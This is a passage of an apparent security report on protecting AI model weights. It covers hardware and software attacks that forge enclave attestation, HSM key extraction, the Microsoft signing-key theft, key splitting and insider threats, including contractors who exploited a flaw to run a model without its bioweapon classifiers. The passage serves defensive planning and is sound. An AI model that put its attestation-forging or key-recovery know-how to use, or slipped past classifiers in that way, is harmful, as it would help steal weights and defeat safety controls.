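*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that interferes with the traffic between processor and memory, which TEE.fail only observes. The attack exploits a lack of freshness, meaning that the processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot tell whether the data is current. A small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module blocks selected writes, so the processor reads the old contents as if they were new.

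The parts cost $159 per device when ordered for ten, excluding labour and research. Installation takes minutes, and the attacker does everything else in software. DDRop runs at full speed, whereas earlier devices for this type of memory were bulky and required slowing the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The team has published the design, so another attacker would not have to repeat the research.

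On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and the hardware signed it. This worked even in Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode. In the default mode, they could also switch someone else's virtual machine into a debug state and read its memory. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

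The two attacks call for different responses. TEE.fail steals a key, so a verifier that learns which key was stolen can refuse it. With DDRop, the key stays in the chip and the signature is genuine, but the measurement is false. Refusing one chip's key doesn't prevent the same attack on another chip.

### Software attacks that produce false reports

An operator can also get genuine signatures on false measurements without touching the hardware. The parts of an AMD EPYC chip communicate over an internal network called Infinity Fabric, which carries memory traffic for the main cores and the secure processor. The motherboard's firmware configures part of this network at start-up, and AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. The secure processor is supposed to ensure that the configuration is safe.

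In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found a gap in these checks. The secure processor did not verify that the firmware had locked the network's settings. An operator could leave them unlocked and divert the secure processor's writes while it was setting up the table that records who may access each page of memory. The writes never arrived, but the secure processor still reported success, and the operator kept control of the table.

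Once they controlled the table, Schlüter and colleagues replaced the stored measurement of a modified virtual machine with that of an unmodified one. The secure processor signed the false measurement, and the forgery worked every time. In another demonstration, they waited until after attestation to turn on a debug feature that lets the hypervisor read the virtual machine's memory. The relevant setting is encrypted, so they could only scramble it, with a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Over 1,006 experiments, they needed an average of 1.97 attempts and never more than 21, and the whole attack averaged 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect failed attempts, so the operator can keep trying.

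Fabricked belongs to a family of attacks on the same internal network, which Schlüter's group covers on its XCA site. In XCA's *Staleus* (2026), a hypervisor forges the data behind the report by making the secure processor read out-of-date memory. This attack doesn't require control of the motherboard's firmware. In BreakFAST, also on the XCA site, the attacker makes the secure processor use its own privileges to change protected settings, which is another confused-deputy problem, this time between parts of a chip. The newest attack, described in XCA's *Mior* (2026), became public in November 2026. It sends the secure processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the real memory protections are never in place.

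Each of these attacks has a different cause, so patching one did not prevent the next, and developers should probably expect more. The attacks don't show that Intel's processors are safer than AMD's. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's checks but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD has published much of its code. Google reviewed TDX for attacks from hostile motherboard firmware and found no weakness, but its reviewers also complained about the lack of documentation. Staleus cannot work on TDX because TDX has no separate secure processor as its root of trust.

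### Attacks after a true report

An accurate attestation report does not always protect the key that the developer releases. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes a software-based attack that corrupts a virtual machine while it runs. The operator uses an undocumented control setting to shift the stack pointer, the value a program uses to find its working data. The program then reads the wrong data or jumps to the wrong instructions.

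The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that researchers recovered an RSA private key from one faulty signature, bypassed password checks and ran their own code in the guest's kernel. AMD rated the flaw medium severity, with a score of 4.6. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, a requirement that usually lowers severity scores. But enclaves exist to withstand attackers with those rights, so customers of confidential computing should give the score little weight.

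*SKYFALL* describes a way to read data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The attack cannot alter the virtual machine, and it may be far too slow to extract a terabyte of weights. But the operator already stores the encrypted weights, so it needs to extract only the 32-byte key.

The table below is current as of mid-November 2026. The dates for Mior and Skyfall come from The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. The wider range of hardware for Fabricked comes from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

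| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Affected hardware | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the memory bus, and control of the host's software | Intel Xeon Scalable (4th and 5th generation) and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | None from AMD; Intel calls it out of scope |
| DDRop | One brief physical visit, then control of the host's software | Servers with DDR5 memory that use TDX, Scalable SGX or SEV-SNP | No simple software patch; both vendors call it out of scope |
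| BadFuse | Control of the host and its stored firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | AMD sees no need for action |
| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Shown on AMD Zen 5; AMD also lists updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware updates listed |
| Staleus | Control of the hypervisor | Shown on AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | AMD accepts it as in scope and has issued an advisory |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | AMD EPYC server processors | SEV firmware dated 12 August; platform firmware due to reach server makers in December |
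| StackWarp | Control of the host, with a thread running beside the virtual machine | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode from July and October 2025; some embedded chips scheduled for April 2026 |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | AMD EPYC server processors | Microcode dated 12 August; platform firmware due to reach server makers in November |

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD and Intel accept that the memory-bus attacks work but deny responsibility for fixing them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's earlier position on such attacks. AMD gave the same answer to another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, and SC Media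 reports that both companies responded the same way to DDRop.

The vendors have a reasonable case. AMD published its exclusion in 2020, so customers had fair warning. Weaker encryption also let the vendors cover more memory. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte, which customers with large workloads need. Cloud data centres also have guards, cameras and locked racks, which stop most people who might try to attach a circuit board to a server.

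An attestation report doesn't show whether a machine is physically secured, so a chip in someone's garage can produce as valid a signature as one in a locked data centre. Chuang and colleagues found networks that admit any machine with a trusted attestation status, wherever it is. These networks use enclaves to avoid having to trust the operator, but the operator has physical access to the machine. Because vendors exclude physical attacks from what their enclaves protect against, these networks lose the one protection they were relying on.

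How much this matters to an AI developer depends on who owns the servers that hold the weights. If the developer owns them, the enclave mainly limits what its own administrators can do through software, and a physical attack requires one of its technicians or a break-in. If it rents them from a large cloud company, the enclave still protects against a hacked hypervisor or a curious administrator. But the developer has to trust the company's building security, so the common claim that confidential computing protects data even from the cloud provider is too strong.

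The third case, in which the developer lets customers run the model on their own premises and relies on enclaves to stop them from copying the weights, is the worst. Such a customer has the machine to themselves for months and can buy the parts for an attack for less than a good laptop costs. On present evidence, no developer should put valuable weights on hardware that a potential thief owns, whatever the attestation report contains.

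Even in a well-guarded data centre, the exclusion covers several routes of attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a provider to grant access. DDRop makes these routes more practical because it requires only one short visit. An accomplice could install the board during routine maintenance without needing to return.

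### From the processor to the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond the processor. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes how this works with Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's GPUs. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the host cannot read the protected region of the GPU's memory. Encrypted data therefore passes between the virtual machine and the GPU through a shared staging area. Inside the GPU, an access barrier protects the data without encrypting each byte. The GPU produces its own attestation report, and the developer should check both this report and the processor's before releasing a key.

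A valid processor report and a valid GPU report do not prove that the two devices work together. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own while running their workloads without any enclave protection. They did not need to break NVIDIA's hardware. The applications they broke this way, including a front end for a language model, all relied on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. Software in a genuine virtual machine would not present another computer's GPU as its own, but once the processor's report is forged, a verifier cannot tell what software is running. The GPU attestation can therefore be trusted only if the processor attestation is genuine.

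A model too large for one GPU also depends on software that the operator runs. The terabyte of weights in the example is about 931 GiB, and each NVIDIA B300 GPU that Yin and Wang tested offered 267 GiB, so the model needs at least four. On B300 servers, customers get GPUs in groups of one, two, four or eight, connected by a shared switching network (the fabric). The operator runs a program called Fabric Manager, which sets up the groups and decides where traffic between GPUs can go.

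The customer can verify the processor's report, the GPUs' reports and the apparent health of the connections. According to Yin and Wang, the customer cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager set up the group, how the operator configured it, or which routes the switches hold. The customer must trust the operator on all three. This reliance resembles the weakness behind Fabricked, where untrusted software also configured a network that carried protected data.

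The comparison is limited because Yin and Wang found a gap in the evidence and did not demonstrate an attack. In their two-GPU test, the GPUs reported that encryption was active on the links between them, so an operator who misdirected the traffic might get only ciphertext. Two customers' groups also ran side by side, each with access only to its own GPUs. The four-GPU groups started up correctly, but Yin and Wang had not yet run computations on them.

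Yin and Wang work at Phala, the company behind dstack, so they have a commercial interest in confidential computing. If anything, that makes their admission of a gap more credible. They suggest running Fabric Manager inside an attested virtual machine and signing the routing state, with a hardware standard for attesting connected devices to follow later. Until then, a developer with a model of this size has to include the operator's fabric software in its trusted computing base.

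### Recovery after an enclave flaw

Firmware updates are the main remedy for the software attacks, as long as the developer then refuses to release keys to any machine that reports an older version. BadFuse undermines this remedy on Milan processors. AMD has issued microcode for StackWarp, which affects the same processors, but an operator with a Milan chip's root seed can run the old microcode and sign a report that lists the new version. The developer therefore cannot tell a patched Milan server from an unpatched one, and the safest policy is to release no valuable keys to that generation.

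Updates also take time to arrive. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and it became public in April 2026. They point out that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do, so that they can patch their servers, even though the cloud provider is the attacker that the enclave is meant to stop. For Mior, the final step of the update comes after publication. The Hacker News reported the attack on 13 November, while AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. Server makers then have to turn it into an update for their customers.

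During such a gap, a developer can stop using the affected machines or temporarily accept the risk. Sometimes a partial fix is available. For StackWarp, one of the researchers advised operators to turn off hyperthreading, which lets two threads share a processor core, on machines running especially sensitive virtual machines. This again depends on the operator, so a developer that distrusts the operator needs evidence that hyperthreading is off.

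Restarting a protected model can also be slow. Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model into a confidential GPU in 287 seconds with standard software. At that rate, the example's terabyte would take about 75 minutes on each server. Their improved loader took 8.4 seconds, so the terabyte would take a little over two minutes. This speed matters when a developer has to update a large fleet quickly, because every model has to load again after a firmware update that loads at start-up.

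Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode updates cannot change current processors' memory encryption, which TEE.fail exploits, and the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Since their disclosure, some operators of enclave networks have begun to verify where machines are, so that users can confirm a machine is in a secure cloud facility. A stricter approach is to keep an allow-list of individual chips in known locations and send secrets only to those chips.

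An allow-list would defeat the simplest use of TEE.fail. A thief who extracted a key from a server at home could no longer use it to impersonate a machine in a data centre, because the key would belong to an unlisted chip. For a developer that rents a fixed set of servers, an allow-list takes little effort and is well worth having, but it is much less useful to a network that wants to admit strangers' machines.

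The list does not prevent attacks on a listed machine, where a technician could install DDRop or the operator could run an unpatched software attack. The developer also has to trust whoever inspects the sites and maintains the list. Relying on location checks means trusting operators to some extent, which enclaves were meant to make unnecessary. This trade-off is sensible for most AI developers, but they should recognise that they are making it.

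The hardest part of recovery is dealing with secrets that may already have leaked. A forged report looks the same as a genuine one, so the developer cannot search its records to find out which machines sent forged reports, and its monitoring system may have accepted them too. The developer has to assume that an attacker may have read any secret it sent to a vulnerable machine. It can encrypt the weights again with a new key and delete the old copies it controls, but the old key still opens any old copy the operator kept.

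## Stolen or misused keys and hardware security modules

An attacker can use a forged attestation report to trick the developer into sending a key to the wrong machine. An attacker can also steal a key outright or take over an account with permission to use it.

Certificate authorities, banks and phone companies rely on HSMs to stop anyone from copying their most sensitive keys. But an HSM does not guarantee that each use of a key is legitimate, because it cannot distinguish an engineer from a thief who has the engineer's credentials.

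This limit matters a great deal for the weights file, because the file's key has to leave the HSM whenever a server loads the model. An attacker who can get that key sent to a machine they control needs only one successful request.

### What an attacker gains

The developer in the example needs at least three sensitive keys. The master key protects the weights. A model-signing key produces the signature that a server checks before loading a model. An identity key signs the certificates and login tokens that staff use to identify themselves.

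An attacker who extracts the master key from the HSM can decrypt file keys on their own computer, and the developer's logs will not record it. They can then open every model whose encrypted file and encrypted file key they have copied. An attacker with the model-signing key can make servers accept a false model. Even a genuine signature shows only who signed the model, so a poisoned model can carry a valid one. An attacker with the identity key can create a valid identity for anyone, including an administrator.

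An attacker who has stolen only credentials for the HSM can do the same things until someone cuts off their access, and the HSM can log each request. Even after that, the attacker still has any file keys they obtained, any signature on a false model stays valid, and any false certificate works until it expires or someone revokes it.

A thief who steals a signing key stored outside an HSM can do as much with it as with one extracted from an HSM, without having to break into the device. A stolen identity key does not decrypt the weights directly, but a thief who can use it to pose as any engineer will get approval from the policy engine, and one who can pose as an administrator can change the rules for key release.

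### Extraction from the device

In 2019 two researchers at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, extracted every key from a major vendor's hardware security module (HSM). According to the abstract of their talk, which Schneier quotes in *Hacking Hardware Security Modules*, major banks and large cloud companies use the vendor's products. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) assumes an attacker who controls the server that houses the HSM but has no credentials for the HSM.

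The vendor let customers install their own software modules. The researchers used this feature to put a debugger on the device, and found a Linux kernel from 2009 and a main process that ran with full privileges. They then fuzzed the HSM by sending it randomly altered commands, and found about 14 memory errors. One of these let a caller run code on the HSM without logging in. The researchers used it to disable the login check, which let them log in as administrator and install a malicious module. They could then copy the device's storage and recover the single key that encrypted all its secrets.

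Ledger's team also bypassed the firmware's signature check and installed a backdoor that survived updates. The backdoor could make the random number generator predictable, so an attacker could have worked out any new keys the owner generated on the same device after discovering the theft.

The vendor fixed the flaws. Ledger warns that its study was not exhaustive and that security may differ widely between vendors and models. HSMs are expensive and sit in secure locations, so independent teams seldom examine them, and a model may have no published flaws only because no outsider has tested it.

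Some extraction attacks do not require running code on the device. EUCLEAK, which became public in 2024, exploits a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon. The attacker measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signs with an algorithm called ECDSA, which uses a fresh secret number k for each signature. If d is the private key, h the hash of the message, r a published value derived from k, and n a public constant, the other half of the signature is:

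s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

The chip has to compute k⁻¹, and in Infineon's library the time this took depended on secret values. GCVE's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists older firmware for the YubiKey 5, a login token, and the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM, as vulnerable. Exploiting the flaw requires physical access and expensive equipment. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) adds that the flaw may affect signing and attestation on the YubiHSM 2. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) describes work at the security firm NCC Group to reproduce the attack, and notes that the extracted key is enough to clone a login token.

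A cloned YubiKey would give a thief one factor of one engineer's login. Losing an identity key from a vulnerable YubiHSM would be much worse. A master key that only encrypts other keys with a symmetric cipher is safe from EUCLEAK because it isn't used for ECDSA signatures.

An attack on the equipment around an HSM may not reach the keys. In 2025 penetration testers broke into Entrust's nShield Connect appliance through a USB port on its front panel. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-59703* describes a way to open several nShield models without leaving evidence of tampering, by removing the label and screws undamaged. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* states that the testers did not reach the HSM card inside or its keys, and that Entrust has issued a software update. This is the vendor's own account, but it is plausible because the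 card is a separate device. The owner should still investigate any unexplained physical access to the appliance, since an intruder in the appliance sits between the HSM and the software that calls it.

Physical attacks on key-storage chips continued in 2026. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-6923* describes a way to extract a key from a TPM, a small security chip used in ordinary computers. The attacker must be physically present and have high privileges, and the vulnerability's severity score is only 3.8 out of 10. The bigger key losses reported in 2026 seem to have involved keys that thieves could copy without defeating a hardware security module.

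### The Microsoft signing key

The best-documented theft of an identity key came to light in June 2023. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, had read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to make login tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted as genuine, so it did not need anyone's password.

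The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the intrusion to a series of avoidable errors. The key belonged to Microsoft's system for consumer accounts, so it should not have opened government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and enterprise keys at a common address without properly updating the software that checked tokens to tell the keys apart.

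The key was also past its planned retirement date of March 2021. Microsoft had been replacing consumer keys by hand, but stopped that year after the procedure contributed to a major cloud outage. Staff received no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

Microsoft could not establish how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack using a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. The Board considers a theft far more serious when the company doesn't know how it happened, because the company cannot tell whether the same method would still work.

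An HSM would probably have helped, because it is built to keep keys from leaving the signing system, and Microsoft's leading theory is that operational errors let this key out. But an HSM would not have ruled out misuse. The same group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account, and an intruder who reached the signing system could have used an HSM to produce signatures. That misuse would have ended when Microsoft removed the intruder, whereas a copied key keeps working until its owner retires it.

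NIST and CISA responded with guidance on login tokens, finalised more than three years after the intrusion. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the guidance covers how to protect signing keys, limit their use and verify tokens before granting access. Cloud providers are responsible for the keys, and customers for configuring their services and reviewing permissions. This division is sensible, but a customer who does everything right is still exposed if the provider loses a key.

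### Secrets managers and stolen tokens

Most organisations keep passwords, access tokens and software keys in a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and, unlike an HSM, normally releases them to approved callers. In the weights example, it might hold the credential that the key-release software uses to call the HSM. An attacker who took over the secrets manager could then use that credential to misuse the HSM without attacking the HSM itself.

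In 2025 the security firm Cyata disclosed 14 flaws, which it named Vault Fault, in two widely used secrets managers. SecurityWeek reported that nine were in HashiCorp Vault, which leaves five in CyberArk products. The flaws included ways to bypass login, impersonate other users and steal the root token, which gives full control (The Hacker News, 2025). The most serious ones let an attacker run code remotely. Both companies issued patches, and CyberArk knew of no attacks that had used the flaws in its products. The flaws are evidence that secrets managers can fail completely, but not that attackers had exploited these two.

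Thieves can also steal credentials where developers use them. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* describes an attack that began in March 2026, in which a compromised software package exposed cloud keys, Kubernetes secrets and AI providers' access keys across thousands of projects. It also reports that thieves resell access to AI models through stolen keys on a grey market, and that some companies lost millions of dollars before they noticed. Both findings come from security vendors. A stolen AI access key usually lets the thief query a model but not copy its weights, unless the account behind it has wider permissions.

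*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists Railway and OpenCode among the companies that lost users' access keys in the weeks before 30 November. It also lists a breach of the password-manager company 1Password, which *This Week In Security* (Kershaw, 2026) reported too. Such a breach does not by itself mean that customers' stored passwords leaked.

Developers can reduce the danger by not keeping long-lived signing keys. Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, gives each signer a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The signer proves their identity with a login token, signs the file and throws the key away. A developer who signed model files this way would have no permanent key for a thief to steal.

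This protection had a hole until November 2026. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that an attacker with one stolen login token could go on signing new files forever. Sigstore accepted public keys for a signature scheme called Ed25519, in which a signature consists of two values, R and S. In simplified form, the verifier checks that:

S·B = R + H(R, A, M)·A

B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, A is the signer's public key, M is the message and H is a hash function. Sigstore failed to reject a public key equal to the curve's identity point, which behaves like zero. With that key, the last term disappears for every message, so the same signature is valid for any file.

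Sigstore relies on timestamps to show that a signature was made during the ten minutes its certificate was valid. A flaw let an attacker get one timestamp within that window and reuse it later with the same signature. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw in the implementations for three programming languages on the day Chainguard reported it. Short-lived keys are still a good idea, but they depend on every verifier enforcing the time limit correctly.

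### Splitting a key among custodians

A developer can reduce its dependence on one device or person by splitting a key. In Shamir's secret sharing, the standard method, the key K is the constant term of a polynomial with otherwise random coefficients. If any three of five custodians should be able to recover the key, the polynomial is a quadratic:

f(x) = K + ax + bx² (mod p)

The five custodians receive f(1) to f(5). In a toy example with p = 17, K = 6, a = 3 and b = 2, the shares are 11, 3, 16, 16 and 3. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key with the formula K = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), which gives 33 − 9 + 16 = 40, or 6 modulo 17. Two custodians together learn nothing about K, because for each possible K exactly one quadratic fits their two shares.

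Recombining the shares puts the whole key in one place, where an attacker could steal it. Threshold signing and threshold decryption avoid this by having each custodian perform part of the calculation with their own share, so nobody assembles the key.

Suppose that an attacker compromises each custodian with probability 0.02 in a given year, and that these events are independent. The probability of getting at least three shares is:

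10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.00008

This is about 250 times better than trusting a single custodian. But if all five keep their shares in the same model of HSM, one firmware flaw could expose every share at once. Give such a flaw a probability of 0.001. The total is then:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00008 ≈ 0.0011

The shared flaw now accounts for more than 90 per cent of the risk. All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has reliable rates for either event. The table applies the same assumptions to other arrangements. In the last row, three suppliers provide two, two and one of the HSMs, and each supplier independently has a 0.001 chance of a flaw.

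| Arrangement | Independent compromise only | With firmware flaws included |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| Three of five, one supplier | 0.00008 | 0.0011 |
| Four of five, one supplier | 0.0000008 | 0.0010 |
| Three of five, three suppliers | 0.00008 | 0.0002 |

Requiring a fourth custodian hardly changes the total, and it makes accidental loss more likely. If each custodian also has a 0.02 chance of losing their share, the probability of losing the key rises from 0.00008 when three shares are required to 0.004 when four are. Using several suppliers helps more. No supplier should provide enough devices to meet the threshold, because a flaw in its product would then be enough to compromise the key.

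Suppliers can be less independent than they look. The EUCLEAK flaw was in Infineon's library, so any two brands that used that library could have shared the flaw. Custodians may also run the same management software, report to the same administrator, or collude.

Custodians who rely on the same evidence can also fail together. Servers load models too often for five people to consider each request, so the custodians would probably automate their approvals. If all five programs accept the same forged attestation report, splitting the key doesn't stop the attacker. Splitting suits a root key that the developer uses a few times a year, because the custodians have time to ask why each request was made.

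Using an HSM from a company other than the data's host also helps. Thales launched a UK version of its cloud HSM service in September 2026, and Biometric Update's *From data residency to key sovereignty* points out that customers can use it with whichever cloud company hosts their data. A breach of the host's own key service would then not expose the master key. The file's key is still on the host's servers when the model runs, so this separation protects stored weights better than weights in use.

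### Rotation, revocation and limits on use

Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. To rotate a signing key, the developer creates a new key pair, distributes the public key to every system that checks signatures, and starts signing with the private key. Those systems stop accepting the old key once its signatures have expired, a step Microsoft left out.

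The Board recommends rotating keys automatically and often, for example every month. If a theft is equally likely at any point in the month, a stolen key will work for about 15 more days on average. The 2016 key was still valid about seven years after it was created. But rotation does not remove an intruder, who can steal the next key the same way.

Rotation is less effective for encryption keys. Replacing the master key is quick because the developer only has to re-encrypt the small file keys. But if a thief already has a file's key, the developer has to re-encrypt the whole terabyte, and this does not protect copies made earlier.

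Revocation cancels a key or token before it expires, but it works only if the cancellation reaches every system that accepts the key or token. In 2023 Microsoft also had to clear cached data from other systems before the forged tokens stopped working. Many organisations are much slower. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found that 64 per cent of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026 (The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break*, 2026). Owners hesitate to revoke a credential because they don't know which programs depend on it. Microsoft's outage suggests that their fear of breaking something is reasonable, and that the answer is to automate rotation and practise it before an emergency.

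Stateful tokens reduce the need for revocation. Most tokens are stateless, so a system accepts them if the signature is valid. With stateful tokens, the issuer records each token in a database, and the system checks that record too. The system would reject a token forged with a stolen signing key because the database would have no record of it. Google moved much of its identity system to this design after Operation Aurora. The Board notes that the design does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. The developer also has to protect the database.

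A developer can also limit what each key can do. If each customer or model has its own key, a stolen key exposes only that customer or model. Binding a token to a particular session stops a thief from using it elsewhere. AWS has callers sign each request, so someone who intercepts one can at most repeat the same action.

A developer can configure an HSM to restrict which accounts may use a key and how often. A daily cap is useful for a key that signs certificates, because an attacker who wants thousands of certificates will hit the cap. It does little to protect model weights, because an attacker needs to obtain the key that decrypts them only once. For that key, restricting where the HSM may send it matters more than limiting how often.

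### Replacing a root key

A root key is harder to replace than an ordinary key because other systems accept it without checking it against anything else. The developer can replace an ordinary key by signing a new one with the root key. If the root key is stolen, its signature can't authenticate a replacement, because the thief can sign one too. The developer has to deliver the new root key by some other route to every server, laptop and backup system that relied on the old one.

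In October 2026, Keystone, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, decided to destroy 18,835 devices. A breach of the company's website had exposed the key it used to show that its devices were genuine, so counterfeit wallets could pass the check, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026).

If someone stole the root key of an AI developer's certificate system, the developer would have to issue new certificates to all staff and machines. It could not rely on the old certificates to decide who should get a new one, so some staff might have to prove their identity in person. Removing the old root at once would stop work, but accepting both roots during the change would let the thief continue to create valid identities.

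The developer can prepare by creating a spare root key, storing it offline in a different supplier's HSM, and installing its public half on every machine. Its machines could then stop trusting a stolen root key within hours. The drawback is that every machine trusts a second key that someone might steal, though thieves have far fewer opportunities to steal a key that stays offline until an emergency.

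## Employees and contractors with legitimate access

The checks described so far keep out people who lack permission, but they do little about an engineer who has it. The engineer in the weights example already has a login, a registered laptop and the right to load the model. They would pass every check on the day they decided to sell the model, because an identity check compares credentials with a record that contains nothing about intent.

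### Four kinds of insider

A malicious insider sets out to steal or sabotage. A coerced insider does the same things under pressure, perhaps because someone has threatened their relatives abroad. A careless insider means no harm but copies the weights to a home computer to finish work over the weekend. An impersonated insider may have done nothing, because someone else is using their account. AI agents with legitimate access can also be insiders.

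The policy engine receives the same valid request whether an employee is malicious, coerced, careless or being impersonated, so it has no basis for treating these cases differently. The remedies differ, however. Fear of prison may deter a malicious employee but not one whose family is in danger. That employee needs a way to ask the company for help without losing their job. Careless employees need tools that make the safe way of working the easy one. Stronger login checks help mainly against impersonation.

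On 9 September 2026, CISA published its first revision of the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* since 2020. The guide has new case studies and advice on AI, remote work and staff who leave on bad terms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. It also covers access control and visitor screening, and treats negligence and honest mistakes as insider threats alongside malice, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). In January, the agency had advised organisations to set up teams that combine physical security, cybersecurity and staff awareness (Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*). The advice makes sense because the warning signs are spread across departments. A manager may know an employee is about to lose their job, while only the security team knows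 about a large download.

SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describes a case missing from the guide it covers. CISA's own acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. A better identity check would not have prevented this, because the director was who they claimed to be and had an exception.

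Some impostors gain legitimate access by being hired. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) lists a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea among the misuses of its Claude models. In this kind of fraud, someone applies for a remote job under a false or borrowed identity. If hired, they receive genuine credentials, and every later login correctly confirms that they are the person the company enrolled. They may also pass a background check if the borrowed name belongs to a real person with a clean record. The employer has a better chance of catching the fraud at enrolment, for example by meeting new staff in person and comparing their faces with their documents.

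Contractors add another difficulty because another company usually hires them. A few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology questions. An outsider told Anthropic about the problem in April 2026, and the company contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but controls on the weights file would not have prevented this misuse because the contractors didn't need the file.

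### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied this material to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. According to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

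While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither. Badge records also don't prove that an employee is present. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge several times while Ding was promoting his company in China, to make it seem that he was at the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

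In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge let the trade-secret convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

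The judge who overturned former Google engineer Ding's espionage convictions described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The copying still went on for about a year, which should worry other developers. The case concerned documents and not model weights, which Google may have guarded more closely. Even so, it shows the limits of two common precautions. A background check in 2019 could hardly have found business ties that began in 2022. Closer scrutiny of departing staff would have come too late, because the files had been outside Google's control for months by the time Ding resigned.

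### Reducing what one person can do

A developer cannot know its employees' intentions, so it has to limit the damage any one of them can do. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (2026) still lists the controls the company planned in October 2024, which include most of the standard methods for doing this.

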